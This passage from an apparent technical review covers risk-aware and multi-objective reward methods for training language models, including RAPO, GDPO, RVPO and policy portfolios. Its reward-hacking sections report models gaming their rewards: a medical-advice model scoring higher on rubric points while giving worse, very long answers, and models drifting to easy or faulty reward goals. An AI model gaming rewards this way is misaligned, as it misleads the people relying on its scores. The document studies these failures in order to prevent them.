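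The covariance update cut the risk to about a third of the ordinary level. The small penalty made almost no difference, and the large one increased the risk, especially with fewer arms. This fits the three-response example, where the penalty's gains and losses roughly cancel at $\lambda=0.1$ if the uncertain response is as likely to be good as bad, and the losses outweigh the gains at $\lambda=1$.

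In further tests, the covariance update did not help when every arm had the same variance, because it is then identical to the ordinary update. It also needs reasonable estimates of the variances. In one set of bandits, the ordinary update's risk was 0.034. The covariance update's risk was 0.008 with exact variances, 0.023 with estimates from five reward models, and 0.052 with estimates from three, so using the three-model estimates was worse than ignoring the variances. When the researchers raised the limit $\varepsilon$ to 200 times the largest value the theorem allows, the covariance update was still safer on average (0.028 against 0.099), but it was riskier in one of 20 problems.

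### Tests on language models

For the main experiments, Banerjee and colleagues trained 20 scoring layers on a shared Llama-3.2-1B model. Each PPO run used one layer as its reward and the other 19 to estimate the variance. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the true reward. The table gives the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-7B ended up no better than it started, judged by its average true reward on 128 new prompts. Each row covers one trust-region radius, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy allowed in the comparison.

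| Radius | Ordinary PPO | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.338 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.462 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.047 |

RAPO reduced the risk by a factor of about 4 at the smallest radius and 14 at the largest, while the penalty had little effect. The paper gives the number of runs behind each Qwen figure as 20 in one place and 60 to 69 in another. RAPO's advantage is too large for the discrepancy to matter, but the small differences between the penalty and ordinary PPO could easily be noise.

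RAPO's advantage was much smaller on Pythia-1.4B. At a radius of 8, its risk was 0.247, compared with 0.378 for ordinary PPO, and at radii of 0.5 and 1 the methods had almost the same risk.

The gains on Qwen are hard to attribute to the theorem. The paper acknowledges that whole responses have such tiny probabilities that every usable update is too large for the theorem to apply. Under the theorem, risk also shouldn't depend on the radius, but the risk of ordinary PPO more than doubled when the radius changed. The benefit was more modest in a test that met the theorem's conditions, with 16 candidate responses to each of 512 prompts. When the reference policy strongly favoured some candidates, ordinary training had a risk of 0.318, RAPO 0.273 and the covariance update 0.234.

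The comparison may also favor RAPO. The radius is an upper limit, and the table uses each run's last checkpoint within it. If RAPO's runs stayed closer to the reference policy, the rows for large radii compare them with runs that moved further from it. This matters less at the smallest radius, where RAPO was already well ahead.

The reward models in this experiment were weak. On average, each agreed with human preferences on 58.6% of new pairs, while guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training against such noisy scores often fails, so a method that discounts unreliable scores has a lot of room to improve on it. There would probably be less room with better reward models.

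### An earlier version of the idea

The same researchers, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, tested a related method in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (July 2025). Assuming independent errors, they proved that a limit weighted by the variances is at least as safe as one based on ordinary squared distance. Their training algorithm left the reward unchanged but multiplied each response's KL penalty by its reward variance, so making an uncertain response more or less likely incurred a larger penalty.

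They trained 80 policies with each method in seven combinations of language model and reward model. The risk fell in all seven, from 0.29 to 0.05 for GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, and from 0.48 to 0.41 in the least favourable case, Mistral-7B with scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average true reward over the 80 policies was statistically the same for both methods, so the benefit was more consistent results between training runs. This benefit shrank when the variances of different responses were more alike, as in the bandit tests.

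In six of the seven combinations, a language model gave each response a range of possible scores. Training used a random number from that range as the reward, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. The errors therefore averaged to zero by design, as the theory requires, but this is not guaranteed with real reward models.

### Errors that every reward model shares

If every reward model in an ensemble overrates long or confident answers, their scores can agree closely and still be wrong. The variance is then low, so neither the penalty nor RAPO protects against the error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found errors of this kind that ensembles did not remove. Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. The final layers in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments differ even less,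 because they share one underlying model.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error mathematically. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent, with the same variance. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

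Adding judges reduces only the second part of the average's error, and the disagreement among them does not depend on $c$. In their tests, a panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the common error. If the true quality of some responses were higher by a certain amount and every judge's error on them were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks the answers.

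Afrin and Shihab had such a check in a small experiment on grade-school math, where five judges chose the best of 32 answers from a weak model. Choosing by the plain average found a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 problems, and subtracting an uncertainty penalty raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one problem. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average either. The model solved only about 3% of problems in a single attempt, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

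The language-model experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Banerjee and colleagues had no outside check of this kind, because they used another reward model's scores as the true reward. If that model shares a weakness with the ensemble, such as scoring long answers too highly, a policy that exploits it counts as an improvement.

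## What if the spread is between several goals?

Developers often score a response on several goals, such as accuracy, format, length and safety. Penalising the spread between these scores discourages responses that do well on one goal by neglecting another.

### How an average hides a failed goal

Suppose one response scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for following the required format, while another scores 5 for both. Their averages are equal, so training on the average doesn't favor the second, even if a program can't read an answer in the wrong format.

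Changing the weights doesn't always make a weighted average favor a balanced response. If the possible responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two goals, one of the first two has the highest weighted average whatever the weights. Choosing the response with the highest minimum score selects (4, 4). *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) explains more generally that weighted sums can find solutions only on the convex part of the trade-off curve between goals, while a worst-goal rule can reach all of it.

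*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of rewarding medical advice by adding up points. An AI judge checked answers from Qwen3-4B against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the reward was the sum of the points for each criterion. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100. But its score on doctors' separate criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

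In another test, the judge gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, with the wording of each criterion unchanged. The score on the doctors' criteria then rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1.

### Standardising each goal

When GRPO trains on several rewards, programmers usually add them up before comparing responses, so a reward with a large range can outweigh a pass/fail one. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that dividing by the group's standard deviation can also hide the size of the gap between totals. With two responses and two pass/fail rewards, totals of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

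Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each goal separately. If $m_j$ and $s_j$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on goal $j$, a response with reward $r_j$ gets

$$Z_j=\frac{r_j-m_j}{s_j},$$

the number of standard deviations by which it beats the group's average on that goal. GDPO adds up these scores and rescales the results across the whole batch. In five runs on tool calling, where a model must call the right function in a fixed format, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO.

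Standardising puts the goals on the same scale, but a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another.

### The soft minimum

Ivan Montero, Tomasz Jurczyk and Bhuwan Dhingra of Apple addressed this in *RVPO*, published in May 2026 and revised that October. Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO) keeps GDPO's standardised scores but replaces their average with a soft minimum. For $M$ goals, a response's score is

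$$A=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right),$$

where a larger $k$ puts more emphasis on the lowest scores. This is the formula for entropic risk, with the goals in place of random outcomes. For small $k$ it is therefore close to a mean-variance objective,

$$A\approx\mu-\frac{k}{2}\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the response's scores across its goals. As $k$ grows from zero, $A$ moves from the plain average towards the response's lowest score, and it is never more than $(\ln M)/k$ above that minimum.

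A response that scores 2 for accuracy and −1 for format has the same mean, 0.5, as one that scores 0.5 for both. But the first response has a variance of 2.25 across its goals, while the second has none.

| k | Uneven response, soft minimum | Uneven response, mean − (k/2) × variance | Balanced response, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −1.75 | 0.5 |
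| 5 | −0.86 | −5.13 | 0.5 |

The explicit variance penalty and the soft minimum agree when $k$ is small. At $k=2$, the variance penalty already gives the uneven response a value below its worst score, while the soft minimum never falls below −1.

Like the mean-variance objective, the explicit penalty can also punish improvement. If the uneven response's accuracy score rises from 2 to 2.2, its penalised score at $k=2$ falls from −1.75 to −1.96. When goal $j$ improves slightly, the soft minimum instead rises at the rate

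$$w_j=\frac{e^{-kZ_j}}{\sum_i e^{-kZ_i}},$$

which is always positive. For the uneven response at $k=2$, format has 99.8% of the weight, so almost the only way to raise its score is to fix the format.

### Balanced answers can still vary

RVPO's variance compares a single response's scores on different goals, so a low value doesn't mean that repeated answers are alike. Suppose half of a model's answers score 1 on every goal and the other half score −1. Each answer has zero variance across goals, so RVPO applies no penalty, even though the scores vary widely from one answer to the next. Another model might always give the same accurate answer in the wrong format. It has no within-prompt spread, but its scores for accuracy and format are far apart.

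An operator who wants the same quality every time therefore needs a different objective, such as the mean-std objective.

### Tests on medical questions and tool calls

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical prompts, with 16 responses per prompt and 300 training steps. Each prompt came with 5 to 17 criteria, and GPT-4o-mini graded each response pass or fail on each one. For RVPO, they treated every criterion as a separate goal and raised $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training, so that the model could learn general skills before the penalty grew stronger.

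In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) tested the models on HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations with grading criteria from 262 doctors. The first version reported one training run per method, and the revision reports averages over five. The table gives the 14B results at the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) and at the end of training, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.

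| Method | First version: best / end | Revised: best / end |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.215 / 0.000 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| RVPO, soft minimum | 0.261 / 0.236 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

RVPO's lead at the best checkpoint barely changed in the revision, so it didn't come from a lucky run. The gap was larger at the end of training because GDPO had lost most of its score, while RVPO had kept most of its own. A developer who stopped GDPO at the right moment would avoid much of that loss.

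The explicit variance penalty was less dependable. In the revised results it matches the soft minimum at 7B, but it trails at 14B and reaches only 0.023 at 3B. This may be partly because it tends to penalize improvement, though the experiments don't isolate the cause.

Separate goals may not be necessary for stable training. In the first version of *RVPO*, another baseline used ordinary GRPO with a single overall score from the judge. At 14B it finished at 0.234, almost level with RVPO's 0.236, although RVPO's best checkpoint scored higher (0.261 against 0.234). In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judging the whole list at once also worked well, raising the score on the doctors' separate criteria to 36.7, slightly more than requiring groups of criteria to hold together did.

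That study also gives a reason for caution about RVPO's gains, because the overall HealthBench score rose there while the answers became less appropriate. RVPO's higher score on the same measure shows that its answers met more of the listed criteria, but only a test on the separate criteria could show that they gave better advice.

The tool-calling task had only two goals, correct calls and correct format, and GDPO and RVPO finished with nearly equal scores. Over five runs, both averaged 71.9% with the 1.5B model, while with the 3B model GDPO averaged 80.7% and RVPO 80.4%. RVPO learned the format more fully during training, but its calls were no more accurate on the benchmark.

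### The easy goal can still win

*RVPO* describes the soft minimum as giving more weight to difficult goals. For pass/fail goals, standardising can instead shift weight to the easy ones. Suppose one response in eight is correct and seven in eight have the right format. After standardising, a correct answer scores +2.65 for accuracy and a wrong one −0.38, while the right format scores +0.38 and the wrong format −2.65. Failing the easy goal produces a much lower score than failing the hard one because it is rarer.

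| Response | Average | Soft minimum, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, wrong format | 0 | −2.30 |
| Wrong, right format | 0 | −0.13 |

The average scores the two responses equally, but the soft minimum scores the wrong answer in the right format much higher. If the two goals are independent, getting the answer right raises the soft minimum by 0.74 on average, and getting the format right raises it by 2.28. Each raises the plain average by 1.51. The soft minimum therefore suits a strict requirement that the model usually meets, such as valid format, but not a hard goal that it rarely achieves.

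The HealthBench results don't show hard goals losing out in this way. In the first version's 7B run, RVPO raised completeness from GDPO's 11.1% to 15.2% and accuracy from 30.0% to 33.3%, while communication quality, the highest-scoring area, fell from 47.0% to 45.1%. However, these are test categories rather than training goals, so the scores don't show which training criteria received the most weight.

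Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when one goal is much easier than another. For a simplified model with two pass/fail goals, they proved that GRPO drifts to the easier one if the combined reward treats both goals alike and gives credit for meeting just one. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics, with a second reward either for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers. Rewarding negative answers imitates a faulty grader, since only about 5% of correct answers are negative.

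The baselines did not include RVPO but did include the hard minimum of the two raw rewards, which gives credit only when a response meets both goals. Training on the minimum collapsed in three of the four settings and stalled in the fourth. With the 4B model and the reward for short answers, it produced guesses of about nine tokens. Only 20.5% of responses were both short and correct, which is the outcome the minimum rewards, compared with 33.2% for another method.

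That other method, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes correctness a condition for any other reward. With pass/fail rewards $R_P$ for correctness and $R_A$ for the second goal, the combined reward is

$$R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the bonus for the second goal and isn't a risk weight. A short wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct one earns $1/(1+\lambda)$ and a short correct one earns 1. On the 4B model, at least one of four attempts was correct on 58.1% of problems, compared with 63.4% when training rewarded correctness alone, and responses were 44% shorter. Liu and colleagues had already found a similar condition useful with GDPO. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers raised a 7B model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

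Some rubrics have more complicated dependencies between criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents these dependencies as a graph and reduces the credit for a criterion when the ones it depends on fail. This improved scores by up to a relative 15.5% over treating the criteria as independent.

### Noise, priorities and the choice of k

An unreliable judge can also receive most of the weight. If it fails one response in eight at random, a response it fails gets −2.65 on that goal. If that response's only other score is +0.38, the random verdict gets 99.8% of the weight at $k=2$. Montero and colleagues acknowledge that the soft minimum doesn't distinguish a weak policy from a noisy reward, and their revision includes tests with deliberately corrupted reward channels. A smaller $k$ limits the effect of any one verdict, but it also weakens the penalty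 for real failures.

Other methods choose the weights using different signals and have their own weaknesses. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to goals whose rewards vary widely within a group and treats low variance as noise. A pass/fail goal that the model meets one time in eight has the same variance as one it meets seven times in eight, so variance can't distinguish hard goals from easy ones. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces a goal's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum. In the example above, a simple version of this rule gives correctness seven times the weight of format. The paper's method improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks, with one training run per setting. But a faulty reward that no response can earn in full will always appear to have room for improvement, so this method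 can also give it too much weight.

The soft minimum also treats all goals as equally important. A low score for tone lowers the result as much as an equally low score for safety. Priority weights have to be applied after standardising, because multiplying the safety reward by 10 beforehand also multiplies its standard deviation by 10, and the division cancels the factor. One option is to replace the factor $1/M$ in the formula with a separate weight for each goal. Doubling a goal's weight then has the same effect as lowering its score by $\ln 2/k$, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. This is about 0.35 at $k=2$ and shrinks as $k$ grows. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the weights inside the exponential, where they multiply each goal's shortfall from an ideal score, so they still affect the result when the rule is close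 to a hard minimum.

Finally, $k$ needs tuning. In the first version's 7B runs, a constant $k$ of 5 had the highest peak score of any constant setting, 0.241, but ended at 0.095. A schedule that raised $k$ from 0.5 to 2 peaked slightly lower, at 0.230, and ended at 0.204. Runs that started at 1 instead of 0.5 ended at zero, although the same schedule was stable on science questions. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule at 7B and used it at 3B and 14B without further tuning, which suggests that it carries over between model sizes better than between subjects.

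## What does drawing the risk weight at random achieve?

Drawing the risk weight λ at random lets developers train or test on many trade-offs between average reward and variance, but it doesn't by itself produce a policy that covers them. If the policy isn't given the drawn λ as an input, training on many draws has the same objective as training on their average. To cover a range of trade-offs, developers need to train several policies or one policy that takes λ as an input. They can also train a single compromise policy for its worst result across the range.

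### Why not choose one λ?

Users of the same system can reasonably want different trade-offs. *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Park and Woo, 2024) gives the example of self-driving cars, where a delivery service may care most about time and a service that carries young children about safety. Developers who want a single model for everyone still have to choose weights, which is hard to do before seeing how the resulting models behave (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026, *Many Preferences, Few Policies*).

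The best setting can also change with the task. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues trained simulated walking robots at three CVaR levels while varying the robots' mass and friction (*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). A level of 0.25 worked best for a four-legged robot and 0.75 worked worst, but for a one-legged hopper the order was reversed. They also had an agent cross a windy grid without falling into lava, and the best level jumped between 0.1 and 0.9 as the wind changed. This second test is weaker evidence because each failure rate came from only 100 episodes. With about ten levels to compare, chance alone could produce gaps between best and worst as large as the ones they found (up to 15 percentage points).

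Random draws avoid committing to one λ, but researchers use them in several ways.

| Use of the draws | Result |
|---|---|
| Train one policy without showing it λ | One policy, suited to the average λ |
| Train a separate policy for each draw | A set of policies to choose from |
| Train one policy with λ as an input | An adjustable policy, if it learns to use the input |
| Score finished policies on many draws | Depends on how one combines the scores |

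### Hidden draws train at the average

Suppose training draws a new λ for every batch but doesn't show it to the policy. The policy's mean reward μ and standard deviation σ are then the same whatever the draw, so its average score is

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\mu-\lambda\sigma]=\mu-\mathbb{E}[\lambda]\,\sigma.$$

Drawing the risk weight λ at random gives the mean-std objective at the average λ. For example, drawing λ uniformly between 0 and 2, or between 0.9 and 1.1, gives the same objective as fixing it at 1. The draws only make training noisier. Each update follows $\nabla\mu-\lambda\nabla\sigma$, so random λ adds $\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\,\|\nabla\sigma\|^2$ to the variance of the gradient. The same argument applies to the mean-variance objective, which is also linear in λ.

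The match is exact for plain gradient steps. Rescaling or clipping each update after drawing λ gives some draws more influence than others. This can shift the trade-off, but the result is still one policy with one trade-off.

CVaR is not linear in its level α, so averaging it over draws of α hidden from the policy does not give CVaR at the average level. For a pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, averaging over α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives $p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. At $p=0.5$ this is about 0.15, while CVaR at the average level, α = 0.5, is 0. But the average is still one fixed objective, so the policy learns a single compromise across the levels.

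### What a policy gains from seeing λ

Here are three policies and their mean-std scores at three values of λ.

| Policy | σ | μ | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

If λ is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the best single policy averages a score of 1, the same as the best score at λ = 1. Matching the policy to the draw, by using C when λ is 0 and A when λ is 2, raises the average to 2.

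In general, write the best achievable score as

$$V(\lambda)=\max_\pi\,(\mu_\pi-\lambda\sigma_\pi).$$

Each policy's score is linear in λ, so $V$, the highest score at each λ, is convex. The average of $V$ over the draws is therefore at least $V$ at the average λ. The difference is the largest possible gain from giving the policy the drawn λ as an input.

By the same arithmetic, testing a fixed policy on random objectives adds nothing to measuring μ and σ once, because the policy's average score over a thousand drawn values of λ equals its score at their average. Taking the lowest score over a range of λ is no more informative. It is equivalent to choosing the largest λ, since σ is never negative.

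Regret, the gap between $V(\lambda)$ and the policy's own score, does give a new criterion. $V(\lambda)$ is convex and the policy's score is linear in λ, so regret is convex and its largest value over a range is at one of the ends. For λ from 0 to 2, the largest regret is 2 for A (at λ = 0), 2 for C (at λ = 2) and 1.6 for B (at both ends), so choosing B minimizes the largest regret.

### Efficient policies that no λ selects

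All three policies are efficient, because a higher mean always comes with more spread. But A scores higher than B whenever λ is above 0.4, and C scores higher than B whenever λ is below 1.6, so B is never the best of the three. If these were the only policies available, drawing λ at random a hundred times would produce only copies of A and C.

A graph of mean against spread shows why. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes each solution as the point where a straight line, whose slope is the risk weight, touches the trade-off curve. The line through A and C has a mean of 2 at σ = 1, so B would need a mean of at least 2 for any such line to touch it.

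Linear weights can miss mixtures too. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, compare an action that always earns 0 with one whose reward has a mean and variance of 1. If the variance may not exceed 0.5, a policy that must always take the same action is stuck with the first. Taking the second action with probability $p$ gives a mean of $p$ and a variance of $2p-p^2$, so a policy that takes it 29% of the time earns 0.29 and stays within the limit. Every such mixture is efficient, but a mean-variance objective never selects one. Its score is

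$$p-\lambda(2p-p^2)=(1-2\lambda)\,p+\lambda p^2,$$

which curves upwards for positive λ and is therefore highest at $p=0$ or $p=1$.

*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that weighted sums of several reward goals can reach every efficient policy when each goal is concave in a suitable description of the policy. Average rewards meet this condition because they are linear in the policy's probabilities, and a KL penalty adds concavity. A penalty on spread is convex, so the result does not cover it.

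A strong enough KL penalty can make the mean-variance objective concave, so that the best policy changes smoothly with λ. For one prompt with pass/fail rewards, the variance penalty adds upward curvature of at most $2\lambda\sigma^2$ times the curvature of the KL divergence. Since $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4, the objective is concave whenever $\lambda\le2\beta$, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. At β = 0.05, which Jiang, Huang and Chen use for their language model, this guarantees concavity only for λ up to 0.1.

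Other objectives can select B. One maximises the mean while keeping σ no greater than 1. Another, the Tchebycheff rule, measures how far each policy falls short of an ideal point in σ and in μ, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights and the ideal at σ = 0 and μ = 3, the largest shortfall is 1.6 for B and 2 for both A and C. Drawing Tchebycheff weights or limits on σ at random could therefore reach policies like B that random values of λ can't. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies that take preferences as input, found that a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule worked most reliably on highly non-convex trade-off curves. However, the ideal point is usually unknown and has to be estimated during training.

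Drawing the risk weight λ at random makes no difference if one policy has both the highest mean reward and the lowest variance, because every λ from zero upwards selects that policy. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on improving the software around AI agents, reports a similar case in which a single version was best on both objectives on one benchmark.

### No sampling rule is neutral

Suppose the objective is $w_1\mu-w_2\sigma$, so that λ is $w_2/w_1$. One natural rule is to draw $w$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set $w_1=1-w$ and $w_2=w$. Then λ exceeds 3 whenever $w$ exceeds 3/4, which happens in a quarter of draws. If the two weights are instead drawn independently and uniformly from the same range, λ exceeds 3 in only a sixth of draws.

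| Sampling rule | λ below 1/3 | λ from 1/3 to 3 | λ above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $1-w$ and $w$ | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Two independent weights | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| λ even between 0 and 2 | 17% | 83% | 0% |
| log λ even, λ from 0.1 to 10 | 26% | 48% | 26% |

All four rules have a median λ of 1, but they differ in how often they produce extreme objectives. At λ = 3, a mean-std objective on a pass/fail prompt scores certain failure above any nonzero success rate below 90%. The first rule gives λ ≥ 3 in a quarter of draws.

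If the draws are hidden, it also matters how the objective is scaled. The weights $1-w$ and $w$ both average 0.5, so the policy effectively trains at λ = 1. Dividing each objective by $1-w$ doesn't change how any one draw ranks policies, but it gives draws with $w$ near 1 far more influence on the average. The penalty on spread then has weight $w/(1-w)$, which has no finite average, so a few enormous penalties may dominate training.

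Drawing the risk weight λ evenly doesn't spread the resulting policies evenly over σ. Suppose the highest mean available at each σ is $2\sqrt\sigma$. The best policy for a given λ then has $\sigma=1/\lambda^2$. If λ is drawn evenly between 0.5 and 2, two thirds of the policies have σ between 0.25 and 1, which is only a fifth of the full range from 0.25 to 4.

*SURF* corrects this kind of unevenness for weights between two goals. It trains policies at a few weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, and adjusts the weights so that the next results are more evenly spaced. Jiang, Huang and Chen tested it on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, trading summary quality against factual accuracy. The standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring policies, divided by the average gap, was 0.65 with evenly spaced weights and 0.30 with the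 adjusted weights. The same correction could apply to λ, but it can only space out policies that linear weights can reach, so it wouldn't find B.

If the objective uses the variance, the effect of a sampling range for λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. In the earlier choice between booking services (a certain 7, or a mean of 8 with a standard deviation of 4), the mean-variance objective selects the dependable service in 94% of draws when λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Dividing all rewards by 10 reduces this share to 38%. The mean-std objective selects the dependable service in 75% of draws at either scale.

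The last choice is whether to allow negative values of λ. If λ is hidden from the policy and drawn evenly between −1 and 1, its average is zero, so the objective is ordinary average reward and the draws only add noise. If the policy can see λ, negative draws train it to seek spread. In the example, a policy D with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3 would have a lower mean and a larger standard deviation than C, but it would still score higher than C for any λ below −0.5. D could suit only someone who can check many answers and keep the best. Sun and colleagues point out that research on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning has not settled on a best risk measure, so the range of λ has to depend on the intended use.

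### Small portfolios of policies

Training a separate policy for each λ avoids the averaging problem. Abdin trained satellite-inspection planners this way at three fixed values of λ. Each planner's mean return was 94% to 96% of the highest possible at the same variance.

The number of policies can stay small because a policy trained for one weighting is often nearly optimal for others. PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), the method in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, uses this to build a portfolio that contains a near-optimal policy for every weighting of several reward goals. It goes through a grid of weightings, trains a new policy only where no existing one is provably good enough, and then removes redundant policies.

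One of its proofs relies on the best achievable score being convex in the weights. Between two weightings where that score is known, it can't lie above the straight line that joins them. This requires only that each policy's score be linear in the weights, so it also holds for λ. In the example with A, B and C, training at λ = 0 finds C with a score of 3, and training at λ = 2 finds A with a score of 1. The best score at λ = 1 could then be as high as 2, but A and C both score only 1 there, so a third run is needed at λ = 1. It finds nothing better. The upper limit now falls in a straight line from 3 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1, matching C's scores, and stays at 1 up to λ = 2, matching A's. Three runs are therefore enough to show that A and C cover every λ from 0 to 2, provided that each run found the best policy. B is still missing, because a portfolio that covers every weighting need not contain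 every efficient policy.

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the portfolio. For $d$ goals it contains at most

$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{a}\ln\frac{1}{b}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies, where $a$ and $b$ set the relative and absolute tolerances. With two goals, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.01$, the limit is about 560, and the relative part of the error may be as large as 20%. In practice, the portfolios were much smaller.

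| Task | Goals | Weightings in the grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Helpful assistants | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The experiments used language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Some policies came from training and others from changing how the model chose its words. Kim and colleagues compared PALM with portfolios of the same size built from random or evenly spaced weights, measuring each portfolio's worst gap on a separate set of test weightings. PALM's worst relative gap was smaller than or similar to the others' in every comparison. Its worst absolute gap was usually smaller too, with a few exceptions among the smallest portfolios.

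This comparison favors PALM, which could discard some of its policies while the other methods kept all of theirs. A fairer test used evenly spaced weights with the same search and pruning, and took a similar amount of computation on average. PALM still usually did better, so its grid seems to help too.

Evenly spaced weights can also add a redundant policy to the portfolio. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the policy with equal weights on the two safety goals gave almost the same answer as the policy with all its weight on the second goal. PALM instead chose weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, which gave a noticeably different answer.

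### Showing the policy its draw

A single policy can cover a range of risk levels if it receives the drawn level as an input. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot this way to follow waypoints without hitting obstacles. They drew a CVaR level uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode and gave it to both the policy and the network that predicts returns. The robot then ran 500 episodes at each level in new environments, with sensors that had either a narrow field of view or sparse readings.

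| CVaR level | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |

The input clearly changed the robot's behaviour. With sparse sensors, collisions per episode rose steadily as the robot became less cautious. With narrow sensors, the difference between 0.67 and 0.59 is within the sampling error, and the robot earned much less reward at the most cautious setting with no visible gain in safety.

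The timing of the draws also mattered. When the robot learned from stored experience, it could reuse the level from the original episode or draw a new one. Drawing a new level reduced average collisions from 0.95 to 0.64 with narrow sensors and from 0.44 to 0.26 with sparse ones. These averages also include results for a second risk measure.

Schubert and colleagues object that training across uniformly drawn risk levels requires far more observations. But Choi and colleagues gave every method the same 100,000 updates, and the robot trained with randomly redrawn levels still had fewer collisions than robots each trained for a single level (0.64 against 0.91, and 0.26 against 0.68).

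*Deep Hedging* (2022) extended the idea to finance. Its trading agent observes its own risk aversion as part of the state, so it can learn policies for many levels of risk aversion in parallel.

Yoo, Park and Woo replaced the single risk level with a complete rule for weighting outcomes from worst to best. A generative network learns to produce valid rules, and training draws rules from it at random. Very optimistic rules can destabilise training, so each draw also includes a number, with an upper limit, for how optimistic the rule should be.

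Yoo and colleagues compared their agent with agents trained separately for each risk measure. Their agent scored 16% to 54% higher in a driving simulator. On simulated walking tasks, it did about 24% worse in the simplest environment and 53% better in the most complex. They attribute the gains to exploration, because an agent that trains under many risk attitudes tries more varied behaviour. If so, part of the benefit comes from varied experience and is not evidence that the agent learned each risk attitude more accurately.

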